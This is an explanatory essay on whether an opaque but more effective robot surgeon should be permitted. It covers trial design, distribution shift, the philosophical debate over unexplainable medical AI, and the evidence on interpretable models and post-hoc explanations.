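Surgeons have run many trials of the size in the first row, so Hinton's claim could be tested. A gap of ten percentage points is large enough to detect easily. If the robot cured 180 of 200 patients and the human surgeons cured 160 of 200, the 95% interval for the robot's advantage would run from about 3 to 17 percentage points. That would be good evidence that the robot was better, but the size of its advantage would still be uncertain.

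The same trial would reveal almost nothing about catastrophes. If the robot caused one in 1% of operations, there would be a 13% chance of seeing none among its 200 patients. Researchers may therefore know that a robot cures more people long before they know whether it occasionally causes a catastrophe. How much this matters depends on the kind of catastrophe. A death on the table already lowers the cure rate if the trial measures cures properly, because the patient counts as not cured. A catastrophe that leaves the patient cured but badly disabled doesn't affect the cure rate, so researchers have to count it separately.

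### Waiting to find out who is cured

Surgeons can see on the day whether a robot has closed a bowel, but they need years to establish whether it has cured a cancer, because a few cells left behind may take that long to grow into a tumour that a scan can detect. Doctors often use five years without recurrence as a working definition of cure. If a trial takes two years to recruit its patients and follows each for five, the final result comes seven years after the first operation.

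A company that updates its software twice a year would release about 14 new versions during a seven-year trial. If it froze the software for the whole trial, the result would apply to a seven-year-old program, and patients would have to forgo seven years of improvements or accept a version whose own cure rate had not been measured. If it let the software change during the trial, the result would be an average over many versions, and the latest might be better or worse than all the others.

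Researchers can shorten the wait by measuring something that appears earlier. Within days of a cancer operation, a pathologist can check the edge of the removed tissue under a microscope. Cancer cells at the edge suggest that some remain in the patient. But a robot could get cleaner edges by removing more healthy tissue, in which case the patient might lose a nerve or part of an organ, and no more patients might be cured. This measure is most useful for comparing a new version of a robot with an older one whose long-term results are known. If the new version leaves equally clean edges, removes no more tissue and causes no more complications, researchers have some reason to think that the old cure rate still applies.

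Human surgeons also change as they gain experience or adopt new techniques, and they don't have to repeat a seven-year trial after a training course. But a surgeon rarely changes all her habits overnight, whereas an update can alter every movement a robot makes.

### Which patients the average describes

In the earlier example, the robot averages 90% because it cures 95% of common tumours but only 70% of a rarer kind, which a fifth of patients have. The human surgeon cures 80% of both. A trial with 200 patients in each group would probably miss the robot's weakness. About 40 patients in each group would have the rarer tumour, and the robot would cure about 28 of them, while the humans would cure about 32. Luck alone could easily produce a gap of four patients, so the trial would have less than a one in five chance of finding a significant difference on the rarer tumour.

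By the same formula, finding it reliably would take about 290 patients with the rarer tumour in each arm. If researchers recruited patients regardless of tumour type, they would need about 1,450 in each arm to get that many. They could save a lot of effort by recruiting extra patients with the rarer tumour, as long as they knew beforehand that tumour type might matter. Searching for such groups afterwards is risky, because a researcher who checks 20 groups at the 5% level has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the robot is equally good for everyone.

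Once the hospital knows which patients the robot treats badly, it can use both kinds of surgeon. If the robot operates on the common tumours and humans on the rarer ones, the overall cure rate is 92%, higher than either could reach alone. The hospital needs a test that distinguishes the two kinds of tumour, but it doesn't need to know why the robot is bad at the rarer kind.

Case selection can create an apparent advantage where none exists. Suppose a robot and a human surgeon are equally good, each curing 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones. If nine tenths of the robot's patients are easy cases, but only seven tenths of the human's are, the robot will cure 90% overall and the human 80%. These overall rates match Hinton's figures, but here the difference comes entirely from the mix of patients. Such selection can happen without dishonesty. STAR could work only on tissue that its instruments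 and camera could reach, so a hospital with such a robot would sensibly send patients with harder-to-reach tissue elsewhere.

Randomly assigning patients solves this problem, provided that the researchers count every patient in her assigned group. Otherwise selection can return during the operation. If a robot hands over to a human surgeon whenever the anatomy looks difficult, and the researchers count those patients as the human's, each handover will improve the robot's record. If they count them as the robot's, the cure rate describes a robot with a capable surgeon standing by, and a hospital that bought the robot to manage without the surgeon could not expect the same rate.

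### When the cases change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases engineers used to train or test a system and those it handles in use. Sometimes only the mix of patients changes. At a hospital where half the patients have the rarer tumour, the robot above would cure 82.5% instead of 90%, although it treats each kind of patient as well as before. If 60% had the rarer tumour, it would do no better than the human. Anyone who knows the cure rate for each kind of tumour can work this out in advance.

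Other shifts make the system itself perform worse. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays from different hospital systems. About a third of the patients in one collection had pneumonia, compared with about 1% in another. The network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, which helped it predict pneumonia only within those collections. It did worse on X-rays from a third hospital system. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found that networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays used similar shortcuts, such as the markers that show which side of the body is which. Tests on more images from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, since the shortcuts worked there.

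A robot surgeon could also learn a shortcut if, for example, the surgeons in its training videos always cut just after a particular instrument came into view. There is already evidence that surgical software can fail after a change of equipment. Yee and colleagues' network was meant to recognise the current phase of the operation, but with the endoscope they used in the live rabbits, its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon chose the phase instead.

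STAR also did worse when the setting changed, placing 83% of stitches correctly on the first try in artificial bowel but 66% in live pigs. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in the animals' size, extra tissue movement, gas leaks, swelling and instruments that bent under load. The learned part of the system did not cause it. The neural network that tracked breathing, trained on recordings from live pigs, was right about 91.5% of the time on artificial tissue and 90% in the animals. A simpler method, which looked for differences between successive camera images, fell from about 76% to 58%. Neural networks therefore aren't always the fragile component, and it helps a great deal to collect training data in the setting where the system will work.

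Researchers can test whether the robot's cure rate holds elsewhere, without explaining its decisions, by trying it at hospitals that had no part in its training and have different cameras, staff and kinds of patients. If it cures 90% of patients at each of ten very different hospitals, an eleventh has good reason to expect a similar rate. This assumes that the eleventh hospital differs from the ten no more than they differ from one another.

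### One fault in every hospital

Every hospital that runs the same version of the software has the same faults, which limits what a trial can prove. If all 4,700 patients in a trial are operated on with one model of camera, a fault that only another model would trigger won't appear, however many patients the researchers add. A trial of human surgeons across many hospitals, by contrast, samples many different ways of seeing and working.

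A fault shared by every copy of the software can be easier to detect than one surgeon's fault. If the surgeon with 200 operations a year picks up a habit that raises her rate of serious complications from 1% to 2%, she has about four a year instead of two, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. If the rate rises by the same amount for software that performs 10,000 operations a year, serious complications go from about 8 a month to about 17. Someone who collects the reports from all the hospitals could notice within a month or two, and the company could withdraw that version everywhere at once.

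Releasing each update to a few hospitals first is a good precaution against faults that cause harm quickly, such as bleeding or burst stitches. It is less practical when the harm takes years to appear. Suppose an update makes the robot cut slightly too close to the tumour, which lowers the cure rate from 90% to 80%, and the first recurrences take two years to stand out. If every hospital installs the update at once and together they perform 10,000 operations a year, the fault will leave about 2,000 more patients uncured before anyone notices it. To prevent this with a staged release, the other hospitals would have to wait two years before installing the update. Checking the edges of the removed tissue would be a better defence, because the pathologists' results would start to get worse within days of the update.

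### What a better trial would leave open

Most of these difficulties are common in medical research, and researchers can address them without knowing how the robot works. Larger trials reduce the role of chance, random assignment prevents bias from case selection, and recruiting enough patients from each known group shows whether any group does worse even though the average improves. Drug trials use the same methods to test drugs whose mechanism is unknown. A good trial is also the only way to learn the cure rate of a fully interpretable robot, because a surgeon could read every step of its program and still not know how many patients it cures.

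Trials are much less useful for finding a weakness that depends on something nobody recorded. Suppose that 2% of patients have an unusual arrangement of blood vessels, and that the robot cures only 40% of them. A trial of 200 patients would include about four such people. The robot would fail to cure two or three of them, along with about 18 other patients, and its overall cure rate would still be close to 90%. A trial ten times as large would include about 40 of them, but nobody would notice their lower cure rate without sorting the patients by their blood vessels. Trials also can't test how the robot will perform with equipment that doesn't exist yet, such as next year's camera.

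Knowing what the robot responds to would help in these cases. An engineer who learned that it finds the tumour's edge partly by the pattern of nearby vessels would know which patients to examine separately and which new camera to distrust. Without that knowledge, a hospital can still have the robot stop and call a surgeon whenever the picture differs too much from its training data. But the robot's designers can test this safeguard only on the kinds of unfamiliar picture they have thought of.

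## The argument that proven outcomes are enough

Suppose that researchers have run a good trial and the robot really does cure 90% of patients. Many doctors and philosophers think the law should then let patients have it, even if nobody can explain how it works. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Medical care aims above all at good outcomes for patients, such as survival and relief from pain.
2. Doctors already use treatments whose mechanism nobody knows, and they are right to do so.
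3. A trial can establish that a treatment improves outcomes without showing how.
4. Forbidding a treatment that has better outcomes than the alternatives costs lives.
5. Therefore, opacity alone is not a good enough reason to make a treatment illegal.

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes the core of this position as an appeal to consistency, which requires AI to meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. A legislature could also be consistent by banning every treatment that nobody can explain, so the argument also needs the premise about lives. If 10,000 patients a year would choose the robot, a ban would leave about 1,000 more of them uncured.

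If this argument is right, a legislature could still ban a robot because nobody has tested it, because it disables some of the patients it cures, or because its maker won't pay for injuries.

### London on theory and testing

The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known version of the argument in 2019. He asks why people expect experts to explain themselves at all. Structural engineers can say why a bridge will stand because they have a nearly complete theory of loads and materials, but doctors have nothing comparable for most diseases. Sparrow and Hatherley quote his examples of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and lithium, which they have prescribed for half a century although it remains uncertain why it steadies moods. London compares such doctors to Aristotle's "empiric", who has learned from experience that chicken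 keeps people healthy but can't say why.

London also thinks that plausible explanations have harmed patients. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles under it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. They could have explained the operation to any patient, because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this explanation was wrong, as women who had smaller operations lived just as long.

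London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that it brings patients some benefit to offset the lost accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues reply that a preference for accurate black boxes may be the lethal prejudice. Their argument is about programs whose output doctors have to interpret and act on, so it is weaker when applied to a robot that performs the operation itself.

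London's proposal is stricter than his rhetoric. He wants regulators to limit each system to tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, to compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about, and to keep auditing it. This fits the usual ranking in evidence-based medicine, where a randomised trial counts for more than a plausible account of how a treatment works. Marzyeh Ghassemi and her colleagues, quoted in Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars*, apply the same ranking to AI. They note that experts still disagree about how paracetamol works, but many randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) likewise argues that trust should rest on validation and on studies of how a model affects decisions.

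This view is common but far from a consensus. Prince and Savulescu's *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* cites a 2024 review that found 27 papers arguing against requiring explainability and 17 arguing for it.

### Trust in a reliable process

London's examples show that doctors rely on treatments they can't explain. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, try to explain why that can be reasonable. They use a theory of knowledge called reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, whether or not the believer can describe it. For example, most people can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how they do it.

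Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. On their view, hospital staff are justified in trusting a dose if the program that produced it is reliable, and they can learn this from four kinds of evidence:

- Developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Developers vary the model's assumptions to see whether the results hold up.
- The program has a history of successes and failures in use.
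- Experts in the field judge its methods and results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that an explanation can't replace this evidence. If a second program explains the first, somebody has to trust the second program, which may be just as hard to follow. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a model that people can read directly. Durán and Jongsma themselves count transparency as one more sign that a system is reliable.

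Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that a good record is not enough on its own. He discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. On about 1,850 ID photos it scored 0.954, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, it did no better than chance, so it had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán denies that this justified believing that a man is a criminal because of his face. The network may have picked up something about how the photos were chosen or taken.

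A cure rate is less vulnerable to this objection than a count of clean tissue edges, because a trial that follows patients for years measures the outcome they want. But under Durán's definition, a reliable algorithm must also be disposed to give true results across an appropriate range of cases, including cases it hasn't yet encountered. A trial records past results, while the next patient needs to know whether the algorithm has this disposition.

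Which surgeon is more reliable can also depend on which patients are counted. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that the more reliable of two decision-makers at one level of description may be the less reliable at another. For example, a robot might cure 90% of all patients, more than a human surgeon does, but only 70% of those with a rarer tumour, fewer than the human does. A patient with that tumour who follows the rule "trust whichever surgeon is more reliable" would get conflicting answers depending on whether she looks at all patients or only at those like her.

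Durán and Jongsma do not endorse a robot that works alone. They treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result. Suppose a program correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma want people to keep making such decisions. A 2025 review of the debate by Blackman similarly finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against unexplainable medical AI as a whole.

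Hinton's surgeon is on the wrong side of that line. Its defenders can reply that a trial of the robot would measure its operations directly, including its judgements during them, whereas a test of a diagnostic program measures only the advice. If the robot often made bad judgements, it would cure fewer patients. But the reply works only for judgements that affect the outcomes the trial counts.

### Lithium and anaesthesia

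Lithium is a good test of the comparison with drugs because doctors don't know for certain why it steadies mood, but they know a good deal about how the body handles it. The kidneys process lithium much like sodium, so a patient who is short of salt retains more lithium. The effective dose is close to the poisonous one, so patients have regular blood tests.

In the late 1940s, American companies sold lithium chloride as a salt substitute, and heart patients on low-salt diets sprinkled it on their food. Several died, as their kidneys were especially likely to retain lithium. Someone who understood how the kidneys handle lithium could have predicted the danger without knowing how the drug affects mood.

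The equivalent for a robot surgeon would be knowing which conditions make it dangerous without knowing how it finds the edge of a tumour. Engineers may be able to learn this from outside, by testing the robot on darker pictures, unusual anatomy and worn instruments. They would also need a measurement during the operation that warns of harm before it occurs, as the blood test does for lithium. If the maker can offer neither, the robot is more opaque than lithium in the way that matters for safety.

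General anaesthesia is a closer comparison, since it happens in an operating theatre and a mistake can kill within minutes. Researchers have identified proteins in nerve cells that anaesthetics act on, but they still disagree about how this makes patients unconscious. Anaesthesia nevertheless became far safer during the twentieth century, in large part through better training and through instruments that continuously measure the patient's oxygen and breathing.

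The record of anaesthesia supports the claim that people can make a treatment safe without knowing its mechanism. But an anaesthetist stays with the patient throughout, watches the readings and changes the dose if they drift. The record is therefore evidence for using an opaque treatment under constant expert supervision, and it provides little evidence about an opaque robot surgeon that nobody supervises. Similarly, a trial of supervised robot surgeons wouldn't establish the cure rate of unsupervised ones.

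### A robot is less fixed than a pill

A critic can object that a drug stays the same, whereas software changes. The aspirin in a trial is the same molecule as the aspirin in a pharmacy ten years later, but the robot may have had 20 updates by then. *A moving target* uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. For example, a surgeon who has learned to step in when the robot pauses near an artery may find that the new version no longer pauses there.

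The simplest reply is that the software does not have to change. A company can freeze a version, and a regulator can treat a substantially different one as a new product that needs new evidence. The comparison with drugs then still holds, though patients would wait longer for improvements.

The other half of the objection is that the robot acts differently in each patient, even when its software is frozen. Patients in a drug trial all swallow the same molecule, whereas each operation in the robot's trial is a different sequence of thousands of movements, which the network generates in response to what the camera shows. A trial of 200 patients therefore tests a drug 200 times but covers only a small sample of what the robot might do.

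Drugs are less uniform in their effects than this suggests. The liver turns codeine into morphine, and some people inherit an enzyme that does so unusually fast. A few children died after having their tonsils out because an ordinary dose of codeine gave them far too much morphine.

An even better reply is that medicine also runs trials of operations. In the breast cancer trials, no two operations were alike, and the surgeons differed in skill and habits, but the trials still showed clearly which kind of operation to offer. Researchers can therefore learn the average result of a highly variable treatment, and a surgical procedure is a better comparison here than a pill.

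The objection still has some force for unusual cases, because people know much less about how neural networks fail than about how surgeons fail. This is a good reason to add tests of such cases to the trial.

### Predicting where a treatment will fail

In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) reject the comparison with drugs for a different reason. They point out that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because users need to understand something of how such a machine works to control the ways it can fail. They also deny that medicine's tolerance of unexplained drugs is an ideal to copy, since it may just be a problem that researchers haven't solved yet.

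Critics of this argument add that trials are slow and expensive, and that developers discard most models before any trial because explanation techniques show them to be clinically implausible. Without this insight, they say, developers would have to send more bad models on to patients or pay for more tests to weed them out.

Defenders of the outcomes argument usually answer that knowledge of a mechanism is less dependable than it looks. London cites a trial that gave large doses of beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, to people at high risk of lung cancer, whom many expected vitamins to protect. The organisers stopped the trial early because those taking the supplement were getting lung cancer and dying at higher rates. Without the trial, anyone who trusted the reasoning would have kept giving out the pills.

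Both sides are right, because they are talking about different uses of a theory. The beta-carotene case shows that it is dangerous to let a theory replace a trial. But once a trial has established the average result, a theory can suggest which patients might be exceptions. The codeine deaths puzzled doctors until they knew about the enzyme, and then they could tell which other children were at risk.

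People can sometimes find the exceptions without a theory. In 1960, two doctors in Melbourne, Michael Denborough and Richard Lovell, described a young man with a broken leg who was terrified of the anaesthetic because ten of his relatives had died after anaesthesia. His own operation went badly, though he survived. The family's history was enough to identify the danger, now called malignant hyperthermia, but the treatment came from knowledge of the mechanism. Later research traced the condition to a fault in how muscle cells release calcium, and a drug that blocks the release now saves most patients. Careful records could also reveal the dangers of an opaque robot, but hospitals would find it harder to work out a remedy.

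If a doctor can't explain how an MRI scanner works, an engineer can, but with Hinton's surgeon there is nobody to ask. Prince and Savulescu discuss the view of Kempt and colleagues that the availability of an explanation is what matters, even if patients never ask for it. Prince and Savulescu respond that with many accepted treatments there is nobody to ask either. This is a fair answer legally, but having no expert to ask is still a loss after an accident.

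### Giving patients reasons

The premise that care aims at outcomes can also be disputed. Sparrow and Hatherley accept the comparison with drugs only for people who care about "medical outcomes, narrowly conceived". They argue that medicine is also a relationship between people. They say respect for a patient requires giving her reasons she could accept, or at least recognise as relevant, and a black box gives her nothing she could evaluate.

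Prince and Savulescu, who defend opaque AI, agree that accuracy isn't always enough. They imagine a woman who has had pelvic pain for ten years. An opaque program recommends a treatment that substantially reduces pain in 70% of patients, while her doctor recommends another that has a 50% chance of working but comes with an explanation. After years without answers, she might reasonably prefer the explained treatment. Prince and Savulescu conclude that a justifiable system must be at least as accurate as doctors and usually needs something more in its favour, such as an urgent situation or a patient who has agreed to its use.

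This is a reason for a patient to turn the robot down, but a much weaker reason to ban it for everyone. Durán and Jongsma make a related point about treatment recommendations. They argue that lack of choice, rather than opacity, threatens a patient's autonomy, and that a patient can lack choice even when the program is perfectly transparent.

The reasons people need also depend on the decision they are making. Patients can have reasons to choose the robot over a human surgeon, such as its cure and complication rates, and citizens can have reasons to support a law that permits it. Neither decision requires a reason for each cut, just as a patient who asks why she is having an anaesthetic isn't asking about the proteins in her nerve cells.

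Prince and Savulescu distinguish clinical decisions from decisions about who should get what. A patient who loses a place on the liver transplant list will want to know whether the ranking was fair, and a high rate of correct survival predictions doesn't show that it was. Under this distinction, where to cut seems to be a clinical decision that a trial can settle.

Surgeons sometimes have to weigh values in the middle of an operation. The nerves that control erections, for example, run along the surface of the prostate. When a surgeon removes a cancerous prostate, cutting wide of it may remove more of the cancer, while cutting close to it may save the nerves. A robot trained on recordings of surgeons would copy the balance they struck, and one trained to maximise cures would presumably sacrifice the nerves whenever in doubt. The patient may have preferred to save them. The robot's maker could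 let the patient set the balance beforehand, and researchers could test whether the robot keeps to it. That would meet most of the objection without anyone having to explain the robot's movements, but the maker has to design the option in, and a trial that counted only cures would not show that it was missing.

### From an imagined surgeon to real rules

The argument still holds in a limited form despite these objections. If a robot has a much higher cure rate in people, the trial counted the other outcomes that matter to patients, and someone watches for failures, then opacity alone doesn't justify a ban. Hinton's question is a vivid example because the cure rates are given in advance.

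The argument can't show that any existing robot should be on sale, because it applies only to robots with a proven cure rate, and no autonomous robot yet has a cure rate in people. *Error Statistics* asks where the figures of 90% and 80% come from, and adds that a human faced with an anomalous case "can throw out the formula and avert disaster".

The argument also doesn't imply that governments should loosen their rules now to prepare for robot surgeons, and the comparison with drugs suggests they shouldn't. Regulators don't require drug companies to explain how a drug works, but they do require them to show that it works. London cites estimates that nine out of ten drugs that seemed promising enough to develop never win approval, and that half of those that reach the final stage of trials fail there.

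Suppose human surgeons cure 80% of patients, and ten companies each claim, based on early tests, that their new robot cures 90%. If robots fail final trials as often as drugs do, about five of those claims will turn out to be false. If those five robots actually cure 70%, and all ten treat the same number of patients, the cures lost by the five worse robots would cancel out those gained by the five better ones, and patients as a whole would be no better off than with human surgeons.

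Selling a treatment before testing it can also prevent the test. In the 1990s, tens of thousands of women with breast cancer had very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow or blood cells. The reasoning seemed sound, and most of them had the treatment outside trials. Researchers struggled to find volunteers for the trials because few women would accept a 50% chance of being refused a treatment they could get elsewhere. When the trials were finally completed, women who had the treatment generally hadn't lived longer than those who had standard chemotherapy.

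### The cost of waiting

Delaying a robot surgeon that works also harms patients, although nobody can identify which ones. Suppose human surgeons cure 80% of patients, the robot would cure 90%, and 10,000 people a year would have it. If the company can't sell it during a seven-year trial, about 7,000 fewer people will be cured. The same delay would prevent about 7,000 failed treatments if the robot actually cures only 70%. On these figures alone, a regulator who thought the 90% claim more likely true than false would expect more cures from allowing sales at once.

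That calculation leaves out the trial's benefit to all later patients. After seven years, everyone knows which kind of robot it is, whereas without the trial they might still be arguing about it. The wait would also be shorter for a robot whose advantage showed up early, for instance in fewer deaths during the operation. Still, delay does harm, which gives regulators a reason not to demand more evidence than they need.

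A trial delays a good robot, but a rule requiring an explanation for each decision would permanently exclude any robot whose decisions can't be explained, however many people it cured. Companies are also unlikely to pay for years of development and testing if they can't sell the result. If a ban covers trials as well as sales, nobody can collect the evidence that would justify lifting it. A legislature that wants to forbid opaque surgeons for now could avoid the worst of these effects by exempting supervised trials and setting a date to review the ban.

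Whether existing rules already prohibit opaque AI in health care is partly a matter of interpretation. Prince and Savulescu state that Australia's medical regulator treats black-box AI as insufficiently transparent and therefore prohibits it. Allens' *Same rules, smarter tools* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the regulator's guidance, describes the guidance more mildly, as reinforcing expectations about evidence and transparency. The difference could determine whether a robot like Hinton's may be used. A company can be transparent about training data, test results and known failures even if it can't explain any of the robot's cuts, but no amount of evidence would satisfy a regulator that required those explanations.

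## Whether explanations or simpler models make care safer

A ban on opaque systems leads to more deaths only where no interpretable system works as well. Hinton's question doesn't include an interpretable surgeon as an option, but interpretable systems may be available for many medical tasks. In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and says she has yet to find a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box.

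### Rudin's argument and her rule

Her argument is mainly about structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or blood pressure. When such tables are well prepared, she writes, deep neural networks often do no better than much simpler models. She learned this while predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Using readable models helped far more, because her team could spot errors in the data, correct them and train again. The most accurate models they ended up with were simple ones.

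Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a method called CORELS did about as well with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. To find such a list, CORELS minimises

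(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity, though. Rudin herself notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that people could probably interpret it if the company published it.

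She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling one anyway would count as false advertising. She accepts that the rule could drive companies out of useful work if governments applied it too broadly.

This is much milder than a ban, and it would not affect Hinton's surgeon as he describes it. If the best interpretable robot cured 85% of patients, the opaque one could stay on sale. Deciding when two cure rates count as equal is the hard part. Telling a cure rate of 90% from one of 89% would take a trial with almost 15,000 patients in each group, so a regulator would have to accept some margin. Somebody also has to build the interpretable rival, and the company that sells the opaque robot has no reason to. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for interpretable models that they then release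 to the public.

### Tables of patient data

The best-known medical evidence comes from Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They predicted which of 14,199 pneumonia patients would die, using 46 facts about each one. Their model adds up separate scores:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each f is a graph that a doctor can look at, and a few extra terms cover pairs of facts that act together. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The interpretable model scored 0.858, and two opaque methods scored 0.849 and 0.846. The interpretable model did almost the same as the best opaque method at predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days.

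Opaque models have improved since then. *TabArena* (2025) is a running comparison of methods on 51 tables from many fields. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of comparisons. In June 2025, a successor to Caruana's model was rated 1,292 and the leading neural network 1,569, so the network would be expected to win about 83% of the time. The gap had probably widened by November 2026, since the opaque model at the top of the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026) had reached 1,957.

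On an average table in the 2025 comparison, the interpretable model's error was about 17% higher than the best method's, and the leading network's was about 7% higher. Whether these gaps matter depends on the task. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy mainly where many features interact, and remain competitive on small datasets. So Rudin's claim still holds for much patient data, but a hospital can no longer assume it does and should run the comparison on its own records.

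Some models that researchers call interpretable are also hard to interpret. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, says the graphs in additive models can be so jagged that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike's version allows only simple, smooth shapes for pairs of features. On six standard datasets, it matched ordinary additive models and nearly matched those that include pairs of features.

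### The model that thought asthma was safe

Caruana and his colleagues revisited a problem that arose in a mid-1990s American project to predict deaths from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. But another method produced readable rules, and one of them was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

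Asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A program that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients who needed that care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew how to fix that, for instance by removing asthma from the data and training again, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what similar patterns they had missed. For example, if pregnant women also got quick treatment, the networks might have learned that they were safe to send home. The project used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but an engineer could correct that by changing one number.

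Testing the networks on more of the same records would not have exposed the fault, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care, so the rule made predictions for them more accurate. A trial that let the program decide who went home might have exposed the fault, but only through the deaths of asthma patients. An interpretable model let people find the danger before any patient was exposed to it.

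It worked because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. When Caruana and colleagues trained their own model, the asthma pattern reappeared, and they could delete or redraw its graph. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. The researchers suspected the same cause but recommended investigating before anyone changed the model. Readable graphs show people where to look, but someone still has to find out whether each surprising pattern is a mistake or a discovery.

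### Images and robot control

A robot surgeon works from camera images, not from tables with labelled columns such as "asthma". Rudin concedes that deep learning brings large gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. Her main example of an interpretable vision model is a network that learns typical parts of objects from its training images. Given a photograph of a bird, it compares the head, chest and tail with the parts it has stored, scores each resemblance and adds up the scores. The user can see that it classified the bird as a "clay-coloured sparrow" because the bird's face resembles a stored one. Rudin reports that such networks have been as accurate as the black boxes their developers built them from.

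That is encouraging, but bird photographs are an easier case than the inside of a bleeding abdomen. The explanation also shows only that the network matched two patches, not whether it matched them by colour, texture or shape. A surgeon would want to know, because blood changes the colour of tissue but not its shape.

There is hardly any evidence on whether explanations or simpler models make robot control safer. Rudin's examples are all predictions, in which a model gives one answer about one case. A learned policy outputs a series of movements, and each movement changes the next image it receives. Nobody has tested an interpretable robot and an opaque one on the same operation with enough patients to compare cure rates, so the data needed to apply her rule doesn't exist yet.

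Robots can be partly readable, as STAR's stitching plans and the gallbladder robot's English instructions show. If a robot also had to label the anatomy before each cut, only its fine movements would stay opaque, and surgeons can't explain their own fine movements either.

### How heat maps and local approximations work

If no interpretable model is accurate enough, developers can keep the opaque one and add a post-hoc explanation. For images, the explanation is usually a heat map. In the simplest version, software calculates, for each pixel in an X-ray, how much the model's score for pneumonia would change if that pixel were slightly brighter, then colours the pixels with the largest effect.

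The map shows which pixels affected the score but not how. A bright patch over the left lung might mean that the network responded to fluid, a rib or the edge of a pacemaker. Explanation methods can also produce reassuring results for untrained networks, as they did in an experiment cited in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025). One reason is that some methods tend to trace the outlines of objects, which are in the picture whatever the network has learned.

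Local approximation works with any kind of model. LIME, the best-known method, fits a simple formula to altered copies of the original case and gives the most weight to the closest copies, so the formula is reliable only near that case. In the pneumonia data, patients with very slow or very fast heart rates were at high risk. A formula fitted around a patient with a very slow heart rate would show that a faster pulse lowers the risk, while one fitted around a patient whose heart rate is slightly too fast would show that it raises the risk. Both formulas are right for patients close to the original case, but a doctor who took either as a general rule would be wrong.

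A formula can also reproduce a model's outputs with a different calculation. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record but not race. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in her data, so a formula based on race might reproduce most of the predictions. A judge would then read the false explanation that the model predicted an arrest because the defendant is black.

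### The dispute over post-hoc explanations

Babic, Gerke and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2021, conclude that regulators should not require such explanations. They say that explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works. They also point out that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. After an accident, an explanation that only approximates the system could mislead investigators. They would rather regulators ask for clinical trials that show how a device performs in the hands of its intended users.

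They make two exceptions. Researchers may find explanations useful for forming hypotheses to test. Like Prince and Savulescu, they also treat rationing differently, and favour an interpretable model for allocating scarce dialysis machines even if it is less accurate. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), also doubt that current methods can help with decisions about individual patients. They add that even a correct account of how a model reached its answer does not show that the answer is right.

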